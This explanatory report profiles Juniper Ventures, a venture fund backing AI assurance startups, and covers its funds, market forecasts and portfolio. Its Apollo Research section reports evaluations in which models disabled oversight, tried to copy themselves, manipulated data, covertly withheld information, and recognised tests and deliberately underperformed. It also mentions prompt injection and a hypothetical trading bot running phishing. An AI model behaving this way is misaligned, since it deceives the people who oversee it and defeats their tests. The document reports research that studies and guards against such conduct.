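# Juniper Ventures: a venture fund for AI safety and security startups

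## The firm, its founders and its money

Juniper Ventures is a venture capital firm in San Francisco that invests only in AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is safe and secure and works as intended. A hospital with a diagnostic model, or a bank whose AI agent can move customers' money, wants evidence of how the system behaves before relying on it. Assurance companies sell the tests, monitoring, security tools and certificates that provide this evidence. Griff Bohm and Nick Fitz run the firm. They launched their first fund in 2024, according to DNV, a Norwegian certification company that has since invested in the second.

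Grants from foundations and other donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. Juniper's partners expect customers to pay for a good part of that work, and early shareholders in the companies doing it to make money. The firm made its commercial case in a 2024 market report. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a British policy paper, takes its definition of "AI assurance technology" from that report.

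Juniper Ventures, the AI investor, is independent of the investment arm of the same name at Juniper Networks, a maker of networking equipment. Juniper Networks' *Juniper Ventures* lists that arm's deals, including Fungible (data centres) and IoTium (industrial networks), in which the AI investor had no part. Some investor directories confuse the two firms. StartupIntros' *Juniper Ventures* covers both in a single entry, and Altss' *Juniper Ventures* combines a Sunnyvale address and a generalist strategy with advertising copy for Mist, a Juniper Networks product. Preqin's *Juniper Ventures* gives the AI investor's founding year as 2024 and places it in Denver, the address on its legal filings. Preqin also lists a third Juniper Ventures, a buyout investor in Palo Alto that dates from 1986.

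### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership. Its limited partners, which may be pension funds, university endowments, companies or wealthy individuals, supply nearly all the money. The general partner runs the fund and alone chooses which startups to invest in. Each limited partner commits a sum, which the general partner usually collects over several years as it finds companies to back.

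The partnership normally lasts about ten years, often with an extension of a year or two. The general partner spends the first few years buying shares in young companies and the rest of the time helping them and waiting for an exit, which is a sale of the company or a stock market listing that turns the shares into cash. It usually earns a management fee of about 2 percent of the committed money each year, plus carried interest, which is about 20 percent of the profit once the limited partners have their money back. Both charges reduce what the limited partners receive, so Cambridge Associates' *2024 Q3 USVC Benchmark Book* (2025), which compiles results from 2,579 American venture funds, gives returns net of fees, expenses and carried interest. Juniper's own terms are not public.

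A foundation that makes a grant takes no shares and expects no money back, so it can pay for results that help everyone but that nobody would buy. A venture fund eventually has to sell its shares for more than it paid, so a startup with no prospect of customers is a poor investment for it, even if the startup's research is useful.

An invented example shows how much more is needed. A fund pays $500,000 for 5 percent of a startup worth $10 million. The startup then raises money three more times, each time issuing new shares that cut every existing owner's percentage by a fifth, which investors call dilution. The fund's holding falls from 5 percent to 4, then to 3.2, then to 2.56. If a buyer pays $1 billion for the company, the fund receives $25.6 million, about 51 times what it invested. If the buyer pays $100 million, which most founders would consider a great success, the fund receives $2.56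 million.

That investment could be one of forty made by a $25 million fund, also hypothetical. Ten years of fees at 2 percent take $5 million, leaving $20 million for forty cheques of $500,000. If twenty of the companies fail completely, fifteen return just what the fund paid, and four return five times as much, those thirty-nine bring in $17.5 million. That is less than the limited partners put in, so whether they make a profit depends on the fortieth company.

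| Best results among the forty companies | Total proceeds | Paid to limited partners | Multiple of the $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sells for $100 million | $20.1 million | $20.1 million | 0.80 |
| One sells for $1 billion | $43.1 million | $39.5 million | 1.58 |
| Two sell for $1 billion each | $66.2 million | $58.0 million | 2.32 |

In the last row the second billion-dollar company replaces one of the four middling successes. Even the single billion-dollar sale gives the limited partners less than 5 percent a year, if their money goes in at the start and comes back after ten years. Two such sales give them just under 9 percent. A general partner with a fund of this size cannot do well by collecting solid, modest businesses, and has to ask of each startup whether it might become enormous. (The example leaves out follow-on investment, in which a fund buys more shares in later rounds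 to protect its percentage. That slows dilution but leaves money for fewer companies.)

### The founders and the team

Fitz came to investing from software for charities. He studied philosophy and policy at Grinnell College, then psychology, sociology and public health at the University of British Columbia. NFX's *Investing Profile* also lists him as a senior behavioural scientist at Duke University. He co-founded and led Momentum, whose product helps fundraisers keep up with large donors by drafting personal messages, suggesting whom to contact next and flagging donors who may be losing interest. Virtuous (2025), a fundraising software company, announced in August of that year that it had bought Momentum, but did not give a price. It said some Momentum customers had reported handling up to five times as many donor relationships, though as the buyer it had reason to choose favourable figures.

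Virtuous still called Fitz the chief executive of Momentum at the time of the sale, more than seven months after the end of the year in which Juniper launched its first fund, so he was running a software company during at least part of the fund's early life. Juniper's second fund received its first commitment about ten weeks after the sale.

Bohm's career is harder to trace. In his biography for MATS, a programme that pairs AI safety research fellows with experienced mentors, he writes that he has founded three successful businesses, sold two of them, and now invests in AI safety. He does not name the businesses. He says he offers founders practical knowledge of how to manage and scale an organisation.

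Esben Kran has a research background, which the other two lack. He founded Apart Research, a non-profit AI safety research organisation whose board he now chairs, and Seldon Labs, an accelerator that gives very young AI safety startups a few months of intensive help. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* also credits him with co-founding the European Network for AI Safety and building DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in language models. Kran also has experience of receiving grants. His earlier biography at Apart Research names seven funders of his safety work, including Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

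Kran is Juniper's platform partner. In venture capital, "platform" usually means the services a firm gives to companies it has already backed, such as help with hiring or introductions to customers, and a platform partner does not necessarily vote on investments. The available evidence points to two founders, Bohm and Fitz. MATS lists Fitz as founder and general partner and Bohm as founding managing partner, and DNV calls Bohm a cofounder. When the second fund registered its offering in November 2025, it listed only Bohm and Fitz as managing members of its general partner, the people who legally control it. No source names a third founder or gives the date when Bohm, Fitz or Kran joined. Kran may already have joined by the time of the 2025 filing, because such filings cover only executive officers, directors and promoters.

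All three partners are listed as mentors in the MATS programme and offer fellows one or two hours of individual advice a week. Fellows bring a project or choose one from the partners' list of open problems, and MATS expects some of the best to found or join assurance companies. Mentoring gives Juniper, which writes some of the first cheques a startup receives, a way to meet founders before they have a company to invest in.

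### The two funds

The size of the first fund, from 2024, is undisclosed, and details of the current fund's size are not public, according to the investor directory Superscout. The directory lists twelve companies in Juniper's portfolio and notes that the firm often leads rounds at the pre-seed and seed stages, when a startup takes its first outside investment, frequently before it has much revenue.

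More is on record about the second fund, which filed a Form D, the short notice that American funds selling stakes privately send to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 19 November 2025 Juniper Ventures Fund II (2025) reported that it was seeking $25 million, had taken its first commitment on 24 October, and had so far sold stakes worth $5.3 million to ten investors. The minimum investment was $100,000, and the general partner expected to keep raising money for more than a year. Juniper has not disclosed the fund's final size.

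The two figures imply funds with very different odds of backing a large success. At $500,000 a cheque, and with a fifth set aside for fees, $25 million pays for forty investments and $5.3 million for eight. If one startup in forty ends in a billion-dollar sale, which is a generous assumption, a fund with forty companies has about a 64 percent chance of holding at least one, and a fund with eight has about an 18 percent chance. The smaller fund would probably never have such a sale, but one would matter far more to it, since $25.6 million is nearly five times its whole capital.

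Reaching a second fund is some evidence that investors liked Juniper's first, or at least its managers. Fortune (2024), in an article on Behind Genius Ventures, another young firm, called the step from a first fund to a second "one of the most statistically difficult leaps to make in venture". But the second fund is weak evidence of performance, because Juniper opened it roughly a year after the first, when hardly any of the first fund's startups could have reached an exit.

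Juniper has also raised money outside its two funds. In March 2026 it filed a Form D for a separate partnership, set up to buy shares in one company's Series A, the round that usually follows seed. According to Newest Business' *Juniper Co-Invest*, a summary of that filing, four investors put in $10.3 million, with a minimum of $300,000 each. The partnership's name gives the company as "Axiom", but several AI businesses use that name and the summary has no further identifying details. Such partnerships let a small firm take part in a round too big for its fund, and let limited partners invest more in a company they like. The $10.3 million is separate from Fund II's total and almost twice what Fund II had reported raising by November 2025.

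Other public sources add little. Private Equity International's *Juniper Ventures overview* lists one fund open since October 2025, which fits Fund II, and another that closed in January 2026, but gives no size for either. Advisers to venture funds can avoid full SEC registration if they file parts of Form ADV, which might include a figure for assets. Alumni Ventures Group, an unrelated manager, reported $425 million there in March 2021, according to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order No. E-2020-0012*. Altss lists an adviser number for Juniper Ventures, but on the profile with the Sunnyvale address and the Juniper Networks product, so the number cannot safely be assigned to the AI investor. Fund II is raising money under Rule 506(b), an exemption that discourages some disclosure because it forbids general advertising of the offering.

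Fitz's profile on NFX, a site where founders look for investors, lists an investment range of $100,000 to $1.5 million and a "sweet spot" of $500,000. These figures are not a record of deals, and they may well be out of date, since the profile still lists Fitz as chief executive of Momentum.

### DNV's commitment

DNV is the only investor in Fund II whose name and contribution are both public. Its main business is managing risk, assuring product quality and certifying management systems in industries where failures can kill people, such as shipping, oil and gas, and energy. It says it operates in more than 100 countries. DNV set up an investment arm, DNV Ventures, in 2020. DNV Ventures has backed 32 companies and sold its stakes in three, according to DNV's *Impact to date*. It also runs a separate fund under the heading "Trust in AI", which DNV presents as a way to strengthen its position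 in responsible AI.

DNV committed $2.5 million to Fund II after working with Juniper for about six months on AI safety and industrial AI governance. Kaare Helle, venture director at DNV Ventures, said DNV did so because safety-critical industries cannot deploy AI widely without assurance, and because Juniper's interest in very young companies suits DNV's aim of building trust in new technologies. He also cited a shared commitment to "shaping the future of the AI assurance industry". Bohm expected DNV's technical expertise and long history of setting standards to help the founders Juniper backs build products that meet real needs.

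DNV has a commercial reason to invest in Fund II that does not depend on the fund's return. Its customers are putting AI into ships, power grids and factories, and they will want someone to certify the results. The investment gives DNV an early view of companies whose tests and tools it might use for that work. DNV also launched a position paper on the assurance of AI-enabled systems in San Francisco in 2026, before an audience that included OpenAI, according to its *Shaping the future of AI assurance*. DNV may accept a mediocre return more readily than a pension fund would. It may also want the fund to favour industrial uses, although as a limited partner it has no vote on Juniper's investments.

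DNV's $2.5 million is a large commitment for a fund of this size, equal to a tenth of Fund II's target. The November 2025 filing does not name the ten investors, so DNV may have been among them. If it was, it supplied nearly half of the $5.3 million. If it joined later and nobody withdrew, its commitment brought Fund II's total to at least $7.8 million. Fund II was still open to further investors when DNV announced its commitment.

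## The argument that AI assurance can be a large industry

Juniper's 2024 market report, *Risk & Reward*, forecast that yearly sales of AI assurance technology, or AIAT, would rise from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The report defined AIAT as software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI. In their policy paper, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways divided the field into five areas, though Juniper may have drawn the field's boundaries differently.

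Alignment technologies make an AI system pursue the goals its developer intended. The paper describes a hypothetical trading bot that runs a phishing campaign without its manager's knowledge. A technique that trains models not to grab resources in this way would be an alignment technology. Security products protect AI systems and the machines they run on from theft and interference. An AI firewall, for instance, checks a model's inputs and outputs to block prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read.

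Auditing tools measure how risky a system is or check it against regulations. They include interpretability methods such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Risk-management tools help an organisation oversee a system in use. Observability software, for example, continuously records a model's inputs, internal states and decisions so that engineers can notice odd behaviour. Digital authentication covers watermarks for AI-generated content and IDs that websites can use to identify AI agents.

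The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps a "portfolio of AI assurance techniques", which lists methods that organisations already use, drawn from past case studies. Despite the similar name, AIAT includes technologies that are in their infancy or do not exist yet. Much of the forecast revenue would therefore have to come from products that had few or no sales in 2024.

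By 2026 Juniper was describing its field differently. Its page for MATS fellows lists eighteen kinds of "assurance infra" in six layers. The last column of the table adds an example of what a company in each layer might sell.

| Layer | What Juniper includes | A possible product |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Energy, hardware, physical networking | Chips that log the jobs they run |
| Cloud | Compute, security, audits | Protection for a model stored in a rented data centre |
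| Model | Data, evaluations, interpretability | Tests of what a model can do |
| Runtime | Inference, guardrails, observability | Filters that check a model's answers as it produces them |
| Distribution | Authentication, agents, integrations | Proof of identity for AI agents |
| Governance | Compliance, insurance, policy | Cover for losses that an AI system causes |

Alignment, the first of the policy paper's five areas, has no heading of its own here, while energy and insurance do. A wider field gives the fund more companies to choose from but makes the size of the market harder to estimate.

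Juniper's investments will pay off only if organisations need, and will pay for, evidence that their AI systems are safe. They must also buy it from young independent companies rather than rely on AI developers or large consultancies.

### The need for evidence

*Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reports that a growing number of British companies want ways to review the AI systems they use. One reason is that a company remains answerable for work it hands to an AI system, a point the investor Dave Garland makes in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* ("you cannot outsource the accountability").

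Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies adopting AI. They use a formula that can also show what reducing the uncertainty is worth:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average return a company expects from an AI system. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how strongly the company dislikes that variation. RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is what the system is worth to the company after accounting for the risk.

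Suppose a bank expects an AI agent to earn $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $6 million, and has a λ of 1.5. The agent is worth $1 million a year to the bank. If testing and monitoring cut the standard deviation to $4 million, the agent's value rises to $4 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $3 million a year for that work. With a λ of 0.5, the same work is worth $1 million a year. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low during periods of hype about AI. Hype brings assurance companies more potential customers, but it may also lower what each will pay.

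The calculation covers only the bank's own gains and losses. If the agent's mistakes hurt people who cannot claim compensation, preventing those mistakes adds nothing to the agent's value for the bank unless a law or a court makes the bank pay for the harm.

Companies may also need evidence that nobody can supply. *Position* (2026), a critique of assurance based on observing a model's behaviour, argues that regulators in several jurisdictions assume a means of verification that only partly exists. Developers and auditors fill the gap with "fragile assurance", which is informative but less conclusive than people take it to be.

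An investor could reply that startups exist to solve such problems, and *Position* outlines something they could build. It suggests that by 2028 a developer could give EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit in a sealed computing environment. The certificate would record how accurately a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, detects its target, and how much the model changes when auditors disable the relevant part. But *Position* also recommends that regulators require only what current methods can show. If they took that advice, assurance companies would lose some of the demand they are counting on.

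### Who will pay

A company that needs evidence may still not buy it. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways named weak demand for some technologies among the main obstacles facing AIAT companies in 2024, along with uncertainty about regulation and about which products customers would want.

Buyers of AI audits are extremely scarce outside rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, because auditors appear where someone with power over a system requires an audit and pays for it. Their organisation, Eticas, sells audits and would gain from such requirements. Most of Juniper's companies are also unlikely to look for their first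 customers in these regions. Still, the explanation fits an earlier survey they cite, in which only 37 percent of self-described practitioners in the field had ever taken part in an audit.

Without agreed standards, buyers also cannot easily tell a thorough test from a cursory one, so they have little reason to pay more for the thorough one. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, lists such standards among the basic components of assurance, alongside testing methods and skilled providers, and notes that each component relies on the others.

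Regulation could create demand for assurance from customers who would not otherwise buy it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest advanced models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, document safety incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Those powers give developers a strong reason to test. But Article 55 does not itself require them to hire an outside tester, and the few companies it covers can afford large testing teams of their own. It does not cover the much larger number of businesses that only use AI.

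Insurers may prove to be more dependable customers. An insurer loses money when a client's AI system causes damage, so it has good reason to insist on a competent assessment before offering cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that assurance companies have much less at stake if they approve a bad system. Insurers could make them more careful by choosing whose assessments to accept. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe a similar effect in commercial property, where owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums on buildings at risk from natural disasters. AI insurers have a harder job because many businesses depend on the same few models, and a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

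Gartner (2026), a market research company, estimates that organisations will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83 percent more than in 2025. That includes $508 million for application security and $433 million for controlling how people use AI tools. Governance platforms, probably the category closest to providing documented evidence that a system is safe, account for $275 million, just under a tenth of the total. Gartner labels nearly half of the spending only as "other". These figures are good evidence that companies will pay to keep attackers out and prevent data leaks, but much weaker evidence that anyone will pay to find out whether a model deceives its users.

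The timing of the work affects how much an assurance company can earn from each customer. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, Pratt reports that assurers said most of their work had been evaluating systems before deployment. A company that sells a single test before launch has to make a new sale the following year, while one that monitors the system after launch can charge a subscription. Investors generally pay more for subscription revenue, which gives Juniper a reason to favor runtime monitoring.

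### Startups and their larger rivals

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expected startups to lead. They argued that most AIAT research is basic research with an uncertain payoff, and that a firm like Deloitte gives up reliable consulting income by moving staff to it, while a startup has no such income to lose. Much of the expertise is also in universities, whose researchers can found companies, as the Oxford academic Stuart Armstrong did with Aligned AI.

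Their own paper contains a counterexample. Deloitte had recently bought Gryphon Scientific, which tested AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and counted OpenAI and Anthropic among its clients. A consultancy can let a specialist take the early risks and then buy it. DSIT found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, of which only 84 specialised in it, according to *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) from ICAEW, the British accountants' professional body. Most of these suppliers therefore have other lines of business, and some may already work for the customers seeking assurance.

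AI developers also compete with assurance companies, since they can test their own models and include the results in the price. Unlike them, an independent company can offer a judgement from someone who does not profit when the model sells, but customers have to believe in that independence. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* warns that even rigorous evaluations fall short if people doubt the assurer's impartiality or competence. A startup that earns half its revenue from one AI laboratory will find it hard to fail that laboratory's model. Losing one customer would matter less to a long-established certifier such as DNV, which has thousands of others.

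Gartner thinks large vendors will probably keep their lead in governance platforms and in gateways, which control the traffic between a company's software and the AI models it uses, because both build on systems that customers already own. Startups are doing better in application security and usage control, where Gartner expects larger cybersecurity companies to buy many of them.

A venture fund can profit when a big vendor buys an assurance startup, but only if the price is high, because a small fund depends on one or two enormous sales. If big vendors buy these startups early and cheaply, the first investors could do poorly even if the industry does well.

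### Testing the $276 billion forecast

Sales would have to grow by about 109 percent a year to go from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. At that rate, they would be about $14.5 billion in 2026, $30 billion in 2027 and $132 billion in 2029, and would grow by $144 billion in the last year. A slower start would require even faster growth later.

Other forecasters expect much less. Gartner puts spending on securing AI at $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. It expects about $16 billion in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade*, an analyst's breakdown of Gartner's data. Dell'Oro, another research company, forecasts an $8 billion market in 2030, according to Developing Telecoms' *Dell’Oro predicts AI security market to reach $8B by 2030*. Dell'Oro says this market started from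 zero and already has nearly 60 vendors. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* covers ready-made software for governing AI systems.

| Forecast | What it counts | Year | Amount | Juniper's figure for that year, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Securing AI | 2027 | $4.8 billion | 6 (on a smooth path) |
| Gartner, in Software Strategies Blog | Securing AI | 2030 | $16 billion | 17 |
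| Dell'Oro, in Developing Telecoms | AI systems security | 2030 | $8 billion | 35 |
| Forrester | Ready-made AI governance software | 2030 | $15.8 billion | 17 |

Differing definitions explain some of this. Gartner's category leaves out most of alignment and content authentication, and Forrester's leaves out audits, consulting and hardware. Together they total about $32 billion for 2030, with some double counting because both include governance software. For Juniper's forecast to hold, everything else in AIAT would have to bring in $244 billion, and much of it was still basic research when Juniper made the forecast.

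One very broad definition would nearly close the gap. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways include "defensive AI", which protects businesses from cyberattacks, in their security area. Gartner expects spending on security products with AI built in to reach $204 billion in 2030, which would bring the total to about $236 billion. But Columbus, the blog's author, explains that this is existing security spending moving to products with AI built in. Most of it would buy protection from hackers, not evidence about whether an AI system is safe. A broader definition also doesn't always produce a larger estimate. Columbus notes that MarketsandMarkets, another forecaster, includes governance, assurance and observability along with security, yet has the same 2026 figure for securing AI as Gartner.

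Juniper's forecast is also large compared with the spending it would depend on. Forrester's $15.8 billion is 7 percent of the AI software spending it expects in 2030, which implies a total of about $226 billion. Juniper's figure for assurance alone exceeds that total, although it includes hardware and services. It is also about three quarters of the $373 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on all information security in 2030.

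*Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, an online post that encourages safety researchers to start companies, guesses that risk and compliance will take a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending. At 5 to 9 percent, a $276 billion assurance market would require $3.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion of AI spending. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, aggressive estimates put the market for AI agents in the trillions by 2030, but conservative ones put it nearer $100 billion. On the conservative estimate, the same percentages give an assurance market of $5 billion to $9 billion.

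Differing definitions make the forecast harder to defend for the UK. DSIT estimated that British AI assurance suppliers generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. That is roughly $1.3 billion, close to Juniper's figure for the whole world in 2023, so DSIT must have counted many firms that Juniper left out. Yet the government projects only a six-fold rise from this broader base, to £6.5 billion by 2035, according to *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is about 18 percent a year. For comparison, DSIT's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* values Britain's mature cyber security assurance industry at nearly £4 billion.

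The other forecasts put the market at tens of billions of dollars at most in 2030. That might be enough for Juniper. If buyers value a fast-growing company at ten times its yearly sales, a company needs $100 million in sales to be worth $1 billion, or 0.6 percent of Gartner's $16 billion. A fund seeking $25 million needs only one or two such companies, so its investments could succeed even if Juniper's forecast is more than ten times too high.

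### How the forecast reached a policy briefing

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways published their paper in July 2024, through the Social Market Foundation and the UK Day One Project, to advise Britain's new government. The opening summary attributes the $276 billion to "new modelling", and the main text attributes it to "recent estimates". Readers can learn that the modelling came from Juniper Ventures only from the questions and answers near the end and the web addresses in the endnotes. The paper gives figures for 2023 and 2030 but not the assumptions that connect them, so readers can't check from the paper what Juniper counted or how fast it expected each area to grow.

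The paper then used the forecast to estimate that British companies could take in almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030 if they won the same share of the AIAT market as they had of cyber security, about 8.5 percent. That is nearly three times what DSIT later projected for 2035, though DSIT's figure may exclude some costs that sales include. The authors acknowledged that the return was difficult to predict. They recommended £10 million of seed grants and £50 million for prizes and other payments tied to results, which would help the kind of company that Juniper invests in.

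Later publications made the source harder to see. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways worked, repeated the figure on its website as "new modeling" without naming Juniper. Moreira Tomei and colleagues credited Juniper in their reference list, but presented the $276 billion as the future value of "AI de-risking", a looser term. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Featured in the 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report*, attributed a report with the same title as Juniper's to the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body. By July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard were attributing the forecast to an "independent market study", although Juniper is a venture fund that makes money if the market grows.

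## The companies it has backed, and what counts as assurance

Juniper has backed twelve companies, according to Superscout, but only four of the investments have been confirmed by the company itself or by an investor in the fund. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) names Juniper among the backers of Goodfire's first announced round. Apollo Research (2026) listed Juniper as an investor in its seed round. DNV lists Apollo Research, Alien and Workshop Labs as the first three investments of Fund II.

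The source for the other eight companies is a directory. Juniper's text for MATS invites fellows to "join the likes of Goodfire, AIUC, and others", which suggests, but does not state, that Juniper invested in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). A second directory, Extruct AI, lists Haize Labs as a pre-seed investment. The investment in Musubi Labs is more doubtful, because Mozilla Ventures names three investors in Musubi's $5 million seed round of February 2025 and Juniper is not one of them. Juniper could still have put in a small sum or joined another round.

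The third column of the table gives the closest match among the six layers on Juniper's MATS page.

| Company | Product | Layer | Source for the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Tools for reading and changing a model's internals | Model | Deng |
| Apollo Research | Tests for deception, monitoring of AI agents | Model, runtime | Apollo Research, DNV |
| Alien | Identity checks for people and AI agents | Distribution | DNV |
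| Workshop Labs | Private AI for sensitive data | Cloud | DNV |
| AIUC | Certificates and insurance for AI agents | Governance | Superscout (directory) |
| Lucid Computing | Location verification | Hardware | Superscout (directory) |
| Haize Labs | Automated stress tests of AI systems | Model | Superscout, Extruct AI (directories) |
| Andon Labs | Tests of AI agents that run small businesses | Model | Superscout (directory) |
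| Gray Swan | Safety and security tests | Model | Superscout (directory) |
| Musubi Labs | Content moderation | No clear match | Superscout (directory) |
| FutureSearch | Forecasting | No clear match | Superscout (directory) |
| Softmax | Alignment research | No clear match | Superscout (directory) |

### Goodfire

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons, small units that each do a little of the calculation. An engineer can print every one of these numbers and still learn very little, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem to have no connection. One remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum:

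x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so for any text almost all the a's are zero. Researchers label a feature, for example "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it. They can then track the feature while the model works, or raise and lower its a to see how the answer changes.

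Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the company's researchers pioneered the use of sparse autoencoders in interpretability. It presents Ember, then the company's platform, as a way for customers to find hidden knowledge in a model and shape the model's behaviour. By February 2026 Goodfire had a "model design environment", which it uses with customers to examine models and data, improve behaviour and monitor models in production.

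Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved one language model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It did so by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. Once a reading of the model's internals has guided training, it is harder to trust as a test, because the model may have learned to represent false statements in a way the tool no longer detects, rather than to make fewer of them. Checking the model's answers against the facts would show which happened.

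In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute, described how Goodfire had also traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in a model's training data and tested targeted fixes. Ai2 makes its training methods and data fully open. With a closed model, Goodfire would need the developer's permission to do the same.

Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. In October 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be much easier to understand than the field had assumed. He re-examined a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cars and cats. He argued that it responds to a V shape that cars and cats share, although researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of hopeless complexity. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026)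 also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford, who called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. If Hilton is right, Goodfire can still sell tools that find and fix particular faults, but it is far from being able to certify that a model has no others.

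Investors have been more optimistic:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Juniper's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed | Named as an investor |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Not named |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | Named as an investor |

SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the date of the Series A. Anthropic took part in that round, and Juniper may have too, since Goodfire's list of investors ends with unnamed "other notable investors". Goodfire's press release for the Series B, in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), calls Juniper an existing investor. The seed round closed more than a year before Fund II took its first commitment, so Fund II cannot have paid for the seed shares.

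The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. OpenAI later considered buying the company for much more, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but Goodfire reportedly turned the approach down. On paper, Goodfire is therefore the kind of rare success a small fund depends on. Juniper's return will depend on the size of its stake, which is undisclosed, and on the price when it sells.

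### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Nobody can observe a hidden goal directly, so the tests look for actions that would serve one. In a typical scenario, a model receives a goal and some tools, then finds information showing that its operators want something different. Apollo records whether the model switches off its oversight, tries to copy itself elsewhere or manipulates data. Apollo may then question the model to see whether it admits what it did.

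In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI counted AI models' covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, across dozens of scenarios. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the researchers saw such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also tested a training method that substantially reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them.

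In December 2024, Apollo found that several of the six advanced models it tested could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This showed much more about what the models could do under pressure than about how often they would scheme in ordinary use. Many of Apollo's later findings are comparisons. In July 2026, for example, it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. If the baseline models carry a risk that the tests miss, the new model could carry it too.

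Models have also become better at noticing that they are in a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists several cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of being tested, and sometimes deliberately did worse than it could.
- Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.
- In May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness that Apollo had seen.

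If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a buyer learns little from the test about how the model will behave in actual use. This is a serious problem for a company that sells behavioural tests, and it helps explain why Apollo now wants to see how developers train their models and also sells software that monitors AI agents as they work.

Apollo Research started in London in 2023 with deception as its main concern, and donors funded its early work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700, for a total of about $3.7 million. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund also gave Apollo a grant to build "black box" scheming monitors, which judge an AI agent from its visible behaviour without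 access to its internals.

Until January 2026 Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It also expected AI safety to become a large market. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, and Juniper was one of ten named investors. Apollo did not give the round's total but said investors had offered more than it wanted.

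The new company had to buy the charity's intellectual property, and it paid the amount at which an outside firm valued it. Apollo also reserved the third seat on its board, and a future sixth seat, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, holds the third seat, but the other two directors can outvote him. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

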